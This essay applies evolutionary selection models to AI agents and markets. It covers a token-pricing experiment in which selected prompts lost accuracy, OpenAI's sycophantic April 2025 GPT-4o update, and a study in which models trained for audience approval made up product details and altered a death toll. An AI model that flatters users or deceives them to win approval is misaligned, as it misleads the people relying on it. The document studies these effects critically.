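where Λ is the rate of group copying relative to individual copying, and *w*_G and *w*_I measure how strongly success affects copying at the group and individual levels. If groups copy themselves a hundredth as often as their members, success must matter a hundred times as much between groups for *λ* to reach 1.

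Teams of AI agents may be an exception. A developer can copy a whole team, including its prompts, tools and division of labour, as quickly as a single agent, so selection among teams could be fast even while selection among companies is slow. Such copying resembles laboratory experiments in which researchers choose whole groups of organisms to breed from. As long as the developer copies complete teams and nobody changes the mix of agents within them, an agent that gains at its teammates' expense cannot spread.

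Outside limits can also weaken competition between groups. In a model that Frank describes, individuals divide their effort between competing with groupmates and producing for the group. An individual that puts a fraction *z* of its effort into competition, in a group with average *z̄*ₖ, has fitness

*w* = (*z*/*z̄*ₖ)(1 − *z̄*ₖ).

An individual's fitness is its share of the group's output multiplied by that output. The stable level of competition is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the relatedness among group members. If *r* is 0.36, individuals spend 64 percent of their effort competing, and the group produces 36 percent of what it could. The restraint on competition weakens when limited resources force all groups to produce about the same amount whatever their members do. A shortage of chips could have that effect on AI firms if it prevented the better-run ones from growing.

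### Group boundaries and the use of AI

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* applies these ideas to people who use AI rather than to AI systems. In its model, some people use no AI, some use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, and some use it as a substitute, asking for the finished product. Substitution wins when everyone can copy everyone else.

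In each generation, people try to match the most skilled person in their group. Their results vary randomly around a typical level that is *α* below that person's skill, with spread *β*. Both kinds of AI use reduce *α* and *β*, but substitution reduces them more. AI therefore makes both poor and exceptionally good results rarer.

Without AI, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5. In one comparison, complementary use cuts *α* by 20 percent and *β* by 5 percent, while substitution halves both. The model's formulas then give the following skills, relative to the person being copied.

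| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Complement | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | +1.37 |

People compare themselves with others and tend to adopt the habits of those with more skill. Substitution spreads because the average person does best with it. But each generation learns from the best learner of the previous one, so a population that relies on substitution improves only half as fast. No individual has a reason to consider this, because the loss falls on later learners.

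*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* tests group selection by dividing 1,000 people into three groups. At first, nobody in one group uses AI, 10 percent of another use it as a complement, and 10 percent of the third use it as a substitute. People learn skills only within their group but sometimes copy the AI habits of outsiders. Complementary use takes over all three groups when 85 percent of encounters are reserved for members of the same group, but substitution takes over when there are no group boundaries.

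These two outcomes come from single runs, and the settings reported for them are odd and may contain a misprint. In those settings, both kinds of AI use cut the typical error by 20 percent, while complementary use preserves more of the spread. Complementary use would then also be slightly better for the average individual, so there would be no conflict for group selection to resolve.

In a broader and more informative test with 100 runs, substitution cut error by 30 percent and complementary use cut it by 20 percent. Complementary use spread through the population only when more than about 90 percent of encounters were reserved for the group. With weaker boundaries, complementary use sometimes became more common by chance, but substitution later displaced it. A further simulation with ten groups also favoured complementary use when the groups had boundaries.

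A threshold of 0.9 is hard to meet because people learn how to use AI from strangers online and from the products themselves, which are the same in every firm, as well as from colleagues. The groups in the model never fail or found new groups. They influence one another only when individuals copy more skilled outsiders, so this is group selection in the first sense.

The paper recommends preserving boundaries between organisations and using a wider variety of AI models. The simulations support the first recommendation under the model's assumptions, but they include only one general AI system, so they do not test the second. They also rely on a model of learning that lacks strong empirical support.

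### When harm crosses group boundaries

Even strong boundaries do not help if the damage falls outside the group that causes it. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) simulated consumers who harvest a renewable resource either with restraint or as fast as they can. The consumers copy more successful neighbours and inherit rules about whom to admit to their land and whether to monitor them.

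In one version, each consumer harvests from its immediate surroundings. The two-level Price equation measures selection over successive intervals. In the first half of the simulation, selection between groups favoured restraint in 96 percent of intervals, while selection within groups favoured it in 12 percent. Restraint still became the most common strategy, and the population survived to the end in 98 percent of runs.

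In the other version, everyone harvested from a single global stock. Selection between groups opposed restraint in 71 percent of intervals, and selection within groups did so in 78 percent. The resource and the population collapsed in every run, after 123 time steps on average. A restrained group saved resources that other groups then consumed, so it gained no advantage over them.

If a firm's AI agents waste its own computing budget, the firm suffers, and competition may favour better-behaved agents. If they overload a website that every firm uses, as the web crawlers in Willis and colleagues' example did, the firm shares the damage with its rivals but keeps the data it collected. Competition between firms then gives it little reason to stop. However, the simulated consumers cannot plan ahead or negotiate, so the collapse does not rule out firms or governments agreeing on limits.

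### Rules for firms that use AI

The rules that spread in the local version resemble principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage shared resources well. One such rule is monitoring, which selection between groups favoured in 94 percent of intervals in the first half of the simulation. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes applying Ostrom's principles to companies in which people and AI agents work together.

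Harré starts with the two-level Price equation and splits selection within firms into selection among people and selection among AI agents. The paper adds two cross terms. The first is the covariance between people's success in the firm and the performance of the AI agents they work with. The second is the covariance between the AI agents' success and the performance of the people they work with. These terms could be useful to measure, since a firm may give its best tools to its most successful staff.

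But Harré's cross terms do not follow from the Price equation. An exact split would weight people and AI agents by their numbers and add a term for the difference between the two group averages. The cross terms instead depend on who works with whom. If everyone worked equally with every AI agent, both cross terms would be zero, however much people and AI agents affected one another.

A worked example about penalties has a firmer basis. Two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. Defecting saves a player one year, whatever the other does. The institution adds a penalty of *λk* years for defecting, where *k* is the player's number of past defections and *λ* here sets the severity. Cooperation becomes the better choice once *λk* exceeds 1, which happens after three defections if *λ* is 0.5. The example shows how a rule can change behaviour inside a firm, but not that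 firms with the rule will spread.

Harré uses a replicator equation in which sets of rules compete. A set's fitness is the benefit it brings through the performance of people and AI agents, minus the cost of enforcing it. Good rules spread if their benefit to firms exceeds their cost, but a rule that protects the public at the firm's expense would lose. The equation assumes that firms with better results multiply or attract imitators, and Harré does not estimate any of the benefits or costs.

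The evidence consists of case studies, including Maine's lobster fisheries and an Amazon scheduling system that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. Harré attributes the system's failure to workers having no say and to a lack of ways to resolve disputes, and treats its abandonment as selection against bad rules. It could equally be learning, since a company that drops a system after protests has changed its own behaviour without any other firm displacing it. Distinguishing selection from learning would require records from many firms, showing which rules each used, how its workforce of people and AI agents changed, and which firms copied it.

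Harré's practical recommendations are also untested. They include clear limits on what AI agents may do, a role for affected people in setting the rules, and penalties that rise from mild correction to shutting an agent down. The paper also suggests letting different organisations and jurisdictions try different rules. That would create the variation that selection between groups requires, but the two-firm example suggests that the variation would have to be renewed as successful groups took over.

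## Behaviours that spread because they travel with a rewarded one

A buyer who picks the cheapest agent also gets its other traits. If cheap agents tend to be careless, carelessness spreads even though nobody wanted it. Traits that vary together are called correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other.

CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* gives an example from the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, where a drought in 1977 killed most of the finches. Birds ate the small seeds first, so the survivors had to crack large ones, which favoured heavy birds with deep beaks. The survivors also had longer beaks, but there was no evidence that length helped them survive. Beak length may have increased only because heavy birds with deep beaks tend to have long beaks too.

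### The Lande–Arnold rule

The selection term of the Price equation gives the total effect of selection on a trait, whether the trait itself affected fitness or only accompanied one that did. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate direct selection on a trait from indirect selection through correlated traits. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, derives the method in three steps.

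First, write the selection part for all the traits at once. With *w* now standing for relative fitness, which is fitness divided by its mean, it is

*s* = Cov(*w*, *z*),

where *z* is the list of traits. Second, find how strongly relative fitness depends on each trait when the others stay constant. These slopes make up the selection gradient,

*β* = *P*⁻¹*s*,

where *P* is the covariance matrix, a table of every trait's variance and every pair's covariance. Third, allow for inheritance. If *G* is the same kind of table but contains only the variation that copies inherit, the response is

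Δ*z̄* = *Gβ*.

The gradient describes the market and *G* describes the variants. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, considers this separation of selection from inheritance a lasting legacy of Lande and Arnold's paper. Because the two are separate, a platform can measure *G* before it sets any price.

With only two traits, token use and accuracy, both measured in standard deviations, the rule becomes

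change in tokens = *β*_T + *rβ*_A,

change in accuracy = *rβ*_T + *β*_A,

where *r* is the correlation between the traits. Suppose *r* is 0.82, buyers avoid agents that use many tokens, and nobody checks the answers. Let *β*_T be −0.5, so that an agent of average accuracy that uses one standard deviation more tokens than average leaves half as many copies as the average agent. Token use falls by 0.5 standard deviations. Accuracy falls by 0.82 × 0.5, or 0.41, although it made no difference to any agent's success.

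The average value of a trait can fall even when selection directly favours higher values. Holsinger reproduces data on 94 bugs that a storm left on the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. Among bugs that were otherwise alike, those with a larger thorax survived better (a gradient of +0.58), yet the survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller than average. Bugs with a large thorax usually had long wings (a correlation of 0.71), and long wings greatly reduced survival (a gradient of −0.74). The indirect effect of the wings was therefore 0.71 × −0.74, or −0.53. This cancelled most of the advantage of a large thorax, and two other traits cancelled the rest. Accuracy could likewise fall in a market where buyers prefer accurate agents, if those agents tend to cost more and buyers care enough about cost.

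### An experiment with a price on one trait

Pilgrim and colleagues built their experiment around token use and accuracy because researchers already knew that language models do arithmetic more accurately when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens.

The twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents were identical except for their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they all got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Extended thinking was off, so agents had to do any working in their visible output. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the other, each output token cost one unit and there was no fine for mistakes.

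Sonnet also created replacements for bankrupt agents by rewriting the prompts of profitable survivors. Neither Sonnet nor the agents ever learned the payment rule or saw any results, so planning cannot explain the outcome.

An agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the average agent lost about 210 units a round in both markets. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition, including the neutral control, in which agents were removed and copied at random.

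| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | New agents per run | Share of largest founding lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 19 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 49 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 48 | 32% |

Penalising token use nearly halved it, and accuracy also fell sharply. Every run that penalised token use ended with lower accuracy and lower token use than every run that penalised mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral control, so selection did not create the link.

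The prompts show how this happened. The founders' prompts were all rewrites of a bland description of an arithmetic assistant. Where mistakes were heavily penalised, later prompts included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Where token use was heavily penalised, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues chose these fragments as illustrations and do not report how common each kind was, but none of them is an instruction to give wrong answers. Someone who read the prompts without testing them might see only a request to be brief.

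### What the neutral control establishes

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral control, which measures how much rewriting alone changes behaviour. After correction for the twelve tests in the paper, the rise is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117, against 0.039 before correction). It may be due to chance, but ten runs are too few to rule out that Sonnet tends to make prompts more elaborate.

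Comparing the markets with the control, instead of with their own first rounds, removes this possible bias. Charging for tokens clearly lowered both token use and accuracy. Fining mistakes raised accuracy, though the evidence is weaker (*p* = 0.041), but final token use in that market (443) was not significantly higher than in the control (383). The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that selection on one trait changed the other only for the market that charged for tokens.

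The control gives an estimate of the transmission term in the Price equation. The market that charged for tokens made about as many copies as the control, so rewriting alone would have raised its accuracy by about 30 points. Accuracy instead fell by 27 points, which puts the effect of selection at about −57 points. Without a control, the estimate would have been −27 points, about half as large.

The market that fined mistakes made far fewer copies, because few agents went bankrupt once accurate prompts had spread. If every rewrite has the same average effect, rewriting accounts for about 11 points of the 57-point rise and selection for about 46. These splits are rough, because rewriting "Silence is mandatory" probably adds less working than rewriting a neutral prompt. An exact split would require running each parent's and child's prompt many times on the same problems, which is possible because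 Pilgrim and colleagues published all the prompts.

The estimates can also be used to check the Lande–Arnold rule. When selection acts on only one of accuracy and token use, the other changes only to the extent that the two are correlated. The rule therefore predicts that accuracy will change more per token when selection acts only on accuracy than when it acts only on token use, by a factor of 1/*r*², or about 1.5. The raw figures give a factor of 2.4, or about 1.8 after removing the estimated effect of rewriting. That is fair agreement for a rule that assumes linear relationships, given that accuracy must stay between 0 and 100 percent.

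The family trees also suggest selection. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from one founder. This never happened in the control, although it made nearly as many copies. But ancestry would narrow somewhat even if prompts made no difference, because the markets drew parents only from the five most profitable agents, and a lucky agent could stay among them for several rounds. A second control, with random profits that copies do not inherit, would show how much of the narrowing comes from this rule.

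### Would it happen elsewhere?

The experiment used one model and one kind of task. The link between tokens and accuracy was unusually strong in this task because the agents had no calculator or hidden reasoning, so an agent that wrote less also calculated less. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds.

On other tasks, extra tokens often improve results only slightly. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that raising an agent's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 percent, but raising it further to the maximum produced no measurable gain. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Charging for tokens might do little harm in these cases, at least at first.

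The link between length and accuracy can even reverse. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested large models on 115 benchmark problems where they had done worse than small ones. Requiring brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points. Some improvement was likely anyway, because Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done badly. On reading comprehension, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

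The replacement rule is artificial too. Bankrupt agents disappeared at once, and in the market that charged for tokens, agents could keep earning money from wrong answers indefinitely. Buyers who check answers would stop using an agent that is right 10 percent of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this but point out that in some fields people cannot or do not check answers.

Buyers may also find it hard to tell what their tokens achieve. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning effort a credence good, a service whose value the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A successful run does not show whether a cheaper setting would have worked. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high effort to the next level, it solved 73 of 89 terminal tasks, down from 76. Each task ran only once per setting, so the drop may be chance, but an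 ordinary buyer has no more evidence than that. A price on tokens does the most damage when buyers, like this one, can see the bill much more easily than the loss of quality.

### Prices on both traits

Most real buyers price both traits to some extent, but neither market in the experiment did. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both as a follow-up. With a correlation of 0.82, the Lande–Arnold rule gives the following predictions for it, in standard deviations.

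| Pull on tokens | Pull on accuracy | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| −0.50 | +0.41 | −0.16 | 0 |
| −1.53 | +1.25 | −0.50 | 0 |

Rewarding accuracy can stop the decline, but it also removes two thirds of the savings. To get the full savings at constant accuracy, market selection on both traits would have to be about three times as strong. Selection would then act on the few prompts that are both brief and accurate.

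A mixed-price experiment would test whether enough such prompts exist. If tokens still cost one unit each, the average agents from the two markets would earn the same when the fine for a mistake was about 340 units. The careful agents would earn more with a higher fine, and the silent agents with a lower one. Researchers would be most likely to see a prompt that beat both with a fine near 340. They would have to raise the payment per answer from 100 to about 460, or the average agent of either type would be bankrupt by the third round. They would also need a neutral control with the same turnover.

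Engineers already optimise prompts for both accuracy and cost. In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a range of prompts, from cheap to accurate, and drops any that another prompt beats on both measures. Its most accurate prompts were competitive with those from methods that ignored cost. But the algorithm selects for a stated goal, as a breeder does, so the result shows that good compromises exist, but not that a market would find them.

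Training can also weaken the link. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own shortest correct answers. On 8,983 new problems, the model used a third fewer tokens and scored 82.0 percent, compared with 82.2 before. This worked because the original model had a lot to cut. On two sets of problems, more than half of its reasoning came after it had settled on its final answer. The concise model still did worse on long problems. With a much larger token limit, it solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hardest problems than the original.

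The rule's predictions are least reliable when the pressure is strong. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) trained small models to answer clinical questions with different penalties on length. A mild penalty cut answers from 256 tokens to about 70 and raised accuracy from 40.8 to 44.0 percent. Doubling the penalty cut only four more tokens and lowered accuracy to 31.9 percent. Doubling it again lowered accuracy to 4.6 percent. A buyer who had tried only the mild penalty would have concluded that shortening answers does not reduce accuracy.

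A uniform price per token may also be too crude. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), tight fixed limits on length cut the average answer from 8,300 to 5,400 tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. A method that adapted to each problem cut it to 5,900 tokens and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. A platform could similarly charge less per token on hard problems, if it can recognise them in advance.

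### Measuring correlations before setting a price

Platforms could borrow a method from plant biology. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Multivariate Responses to Selection*, Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) analysed a field experiment with 50 inbred lines of morning glory and twelve plants from each. Plants in a line are nearly identical genetically, so differences between lines are mostly inherited, while differences within a line come from soil, weather and luck. Selection favoured early flowering and had no detectable direct effect on final size. The researchers still predicted that the next generation would have about nine fewer leaves, because lines that flowered early also tended to be small.

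A platform could take 50 system prompts, run each one twelve times on the same tasks, and record token use, accuracy and any other behaviour it cares about. *G* should use the correlations between the prompts' averages, not those among runs of the same prompt, because copying a prompt does not copy the chance variation between its runs. The figure of 0.82 from Pilgrim and colleagues mixes both kinds of correlation, so it only approximates what the rule requires. Multiplying *G* by the planned gradient then gives a forecast for every trait, including traits that selection does not directly target.

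The correlation between a rewarded behaviour and one that spreads with it has to be measured separately for each model. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, used system prompts to give 275 personas to thirteen small open models. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas endorsed users' opinions more often. The correlation between agreeableness and endorsement was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. A platform that rewarded friendly prompts could get more flattery on one model and less on another.

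It is hard to guess which traits to include. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models were also more sycophantic. The instructions for writing warmer answers required every factual detail to stay the same, so nobody could have found that link by reading them.

Some valuable traits are only weakly correlated with the rewarded one. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tested AI agents as office workers in simulated companies. Across fifteen models, general capability correlated at 0.30 with keeping confidences and at 0.87 with performance on all other checks. Buyers who choose the most capable model should therefore expect only about a third as much improvement in discretion as in the rest of the work, measured in standard deviations. The 0.30 correlation is based on only 36 checks and its true value could be zero,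 which is another reason to test discretion directly.

A forecast can still fail because of a trait that nobody measured. Stinchcombe and colleagues recommend also calculating the covariance between fitness and each trait, which includes the influence of unmeasured traits. A platform could do this by trying the new price on a small part of its market and recording which prompts people copy. If accuracy falls faster than *Gβ* predicts, something else that affects success is probably lowering it. The platform would have to repeat the measurements as the price took effect, because the correlations among the surviving prompts may differ from those among the prompts first tested.

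## What buyers and users have rewarded so far

Researchers have to infer what the wider AI market rewards from records of what people buy, use and complain about, because nobody set its terms the way a platform operator sets its own prices. These records mix the effects of selection with those of retraining. Often the only evidence is a stated preference, such as a rating or a protest, and it is unclear whether any model gained or lost as a result.

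### Price, speed and capability

The evidence of selection is best for price, speed and measured capability, because OpenRouter records the use of model versions that don't change after release. Zhang and colleagues estimated how each version's share of tokens between February 2024 and May 2026 depended on its features. The table converts their main estimates into the difference in share between two versions that differ in only one measured feature.

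| How one version differs from the other | Its share compared with the other's |
|---|---|
| Capability higher by a tenth of a standard deviation | +32% |
| Half the price | +61% |
| Output twice as fast | +12% |
| Twice the context window (the text it can take in at once) | +16% |
| Reasons at length before answering | −86% |

Halving the price therefore raises share about as much as a capability lead of a sixth of a standard deviation. Speed and context length matter much less, and their effects are uncertain.

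The penalty for reasoning models resembles the charge for tokens in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the extra tokens these models use on a given task. But the penalty applies at equal capability, and reasoning generally makes a model more capable, so the gain in capability can outweigh the penalty. The penalty is 57 percent in an alternative estimate that allows for closer competition among one developer's own versions.

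*State of AI* compares prices and use without adjusting for capability, and finds that a price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Zhang and colleagues' estimate, which does adjust for capability, implies about 7 percent. Expensive models tend to be better, so the unadjusted comparison probably hides much of the effect of price. The adjusted figure may also be too low, since benchmarks miss some of what buyers pay for.

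Models also rank differently by token use than by spending. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion of those tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn, reports that the other three, all from the US, handled 19 trillion. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending on software implementation, the largest spending category, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10 percent.

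These figures increasingly describe what developers choose for automated work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts agents' share of tokens at 79 percent in November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025. ChatGPT offers better evidence of what people like in a conversation, but its models change over time.

### Agreeableness and the April 2025 update

In the clearest case of a market rewarding flattery, the model changed but its users did not switch products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

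OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT‑4o's training. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

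Users also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small A/B test, which compared users' reactions to the new and existing versions, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released it. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

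In the Price equation, the rise in flattery counts as transmission, because OpenAI altered the model and gave the new version to everyone. The A/B test was a form of selection, with OpenAI choosing between versions as a breeder would. Competition between products had no visible role, since people received the new version without choosing it, and OpenAI reports no loss of users before the withdrawal. The case is good evidence that immediate approval can push training towards flattery, but not that flattering chatbots take users from frank ones. Even the effect of the ratings is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish their separate effects.

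There is a general reason to expect ratings to reward style. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, points out that when a person compares two correct answers, the choice reinforces something other than correctness, such as brevity, clarity or an authoritative voice. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, more comparisons will be between two correct answers.

### Attachment and the return of GPT-4o

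Some users showed their loyalty to a particular model when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users objected to the new model's colder persona, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, and many posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

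OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as quoted in TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*. He also said that OpenAI would let usage guide how long it offered the model.

Emotional attachment was only one of the protesters' reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 27 percent. Other posts complained about disrupted work or the loss of choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed about 57,000 posts and found that 30 percent concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and 10 percent concerned users'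 rights and AI governance. Both studies cover only people who posted about the controversy, so neither shows how common attachment was among all ChatGPT users.

It is also unclear whether the new models lacked what people missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes the claim that GPT-4o's successors had lost empathy. The protesters were not asking for the flattering April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

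GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. When OpenAI (2026) announced at the end of January that it would retire the model, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. This figure understates the model's appeal, because VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* describes its return only on paid plans. If one user in twenty had such a plan, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. People also had to select GPT-4o themselves, while a newer model was the default. Even so, only a small minority was keeping the model in use, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

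GPT-4o's style spread much further through the training of later models than through users' loyalty to GPT-4o itself. Loyalty preserved a model that very few people used. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a better personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Almost everyone else used these later models, so GPT-4o's share alone would make its style appear to be dying out. The size of the change is unknown because OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much warmer the later models were.

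Developers who pay by the token showed little of this loyalty. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's share of paid revenue on OpenRouter rose to 18 percent, then fell below 1 percent within about a year of its launch. This decline is close to typical. When a model's developer gives final notice that it will retire a version, the median version has 2.5 percent of its peak share left.

Role-play may be an exception. Model versions lose share much more slowly there than in programming, and Zhang and colleagues detected no effect of capability on which model people chose within role-play applications. That would fit with people preferring a character they know. However, new versions also catch on slowly in role-play, which can hide their later decline, and the records for each application include only its ten most-used models.

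Attachment could also make a harmful behaviour harder to remove. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that it makes later safety updates politically or commercially difficult. The August reversal shows that this difficulty can be enough to change a company's plans, and the February retirement shows that it need not last. By then, some users had started building their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI also kept the model available to developers through its API, so its removal from ChatGPT did not end its use.

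### Compliance with requests

There is much less evidence on whether models gain users by refusing less. In the January announcement, OpenAI said users wanted fewer unnecessary refusals and fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", and it promised updates. OpenAI intended to act on this stated preference through training, but that does not show that people left for less cautious rivals.

According to usage records in *State of AI*, more than half of open-model use was role-play or storytelling, and adult content made up about 15 percent of role-play tokens across all models. Users may have chosen open models because those models refuse fewer such requests. But open models are also cheaper, and the study did not measure refusals. A better test would compare fixed model versions with similar prices and capabilities but different refusal rates.

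Buyers may shape AI models more than the average user does. The Marginal Revolution post argues that armed forces value obedience extremely highly, so their spending will favour models that follow even bad orders. It considers consumers a relatively benign influence, though they reward sycophancy as well as usefulness. The argument is plausible, but the post gives no data on what military buyers have chosen.

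### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to compete for approval. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

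For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the messages that won a majority. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They compared the trained models with the originals on new material and had GPT-4o look for misconduct.

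The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50 the trained model scored against its original version.

| Market | Model | Gain | Type of misconduct | Messages affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
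| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric also increased in the election task, and encouragement of harmful behaviour increased in the social media task. The trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case in one sales pitch, and changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 in one post.

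The paper's best-known figures make the link between sales and deception look simpler than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. The run with the larger sales gain had only a 5.7 percent rise in deception. The percentages are also relative increases from low starting points, so the 14.0 percent rise was from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of pitches.

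The misconduct that El and Zou measured cannot explain most of the audience's approval. In Llama's sales run, misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points and the win rate by 5.9. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. The same calculation for Qwen's social media run gives an upper limit of about two fifths. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

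El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. Real people therefore shared the simulated audience's preference, but too few of the pitches were misleading for the test to show that people preferred deception.

Some of the misconduct may be a side effect of fine-tuning itself. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, and a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would be a useful additional control. The experiment changed each model by training it, and no honest seller lost customers to a dishonest one. It is therefore evidence of what companies may get if they optimise for approval, but only indirect evidence of what blind selection would favour.

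### Do buyers reward trustworthy models?

A more hopeful view is that buyers abandon models that let them down, so competition favours trustworthy ones. *State of AI* offers some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about thirteen times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but processed more tokens, while some of the cheapest models were hardly used. Anthropic's models received more than 60 percent of spending on programming for most of the period studied. The report concludes that many customers will pay more for good reasoning and reliability.

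That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the study did not measure reliability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if more capable models are also more reliable, some of the apparent effect of capability in their own estimates is an effect of reliability. This would support the hopeful view, but the records cannot separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a capability lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about 21 in programming, 5 in health and 1.7 in trivia. They suggest this is because a coding agent fails when its model fails, while a trivia application does not. That explains health less well, because mistakes there can be very serious. But a patient may never discover that an answer was wrong, whereas a programmer soon sees that the code does not run. Buyers may therefore reward reliability mainly where failures are easy to see.

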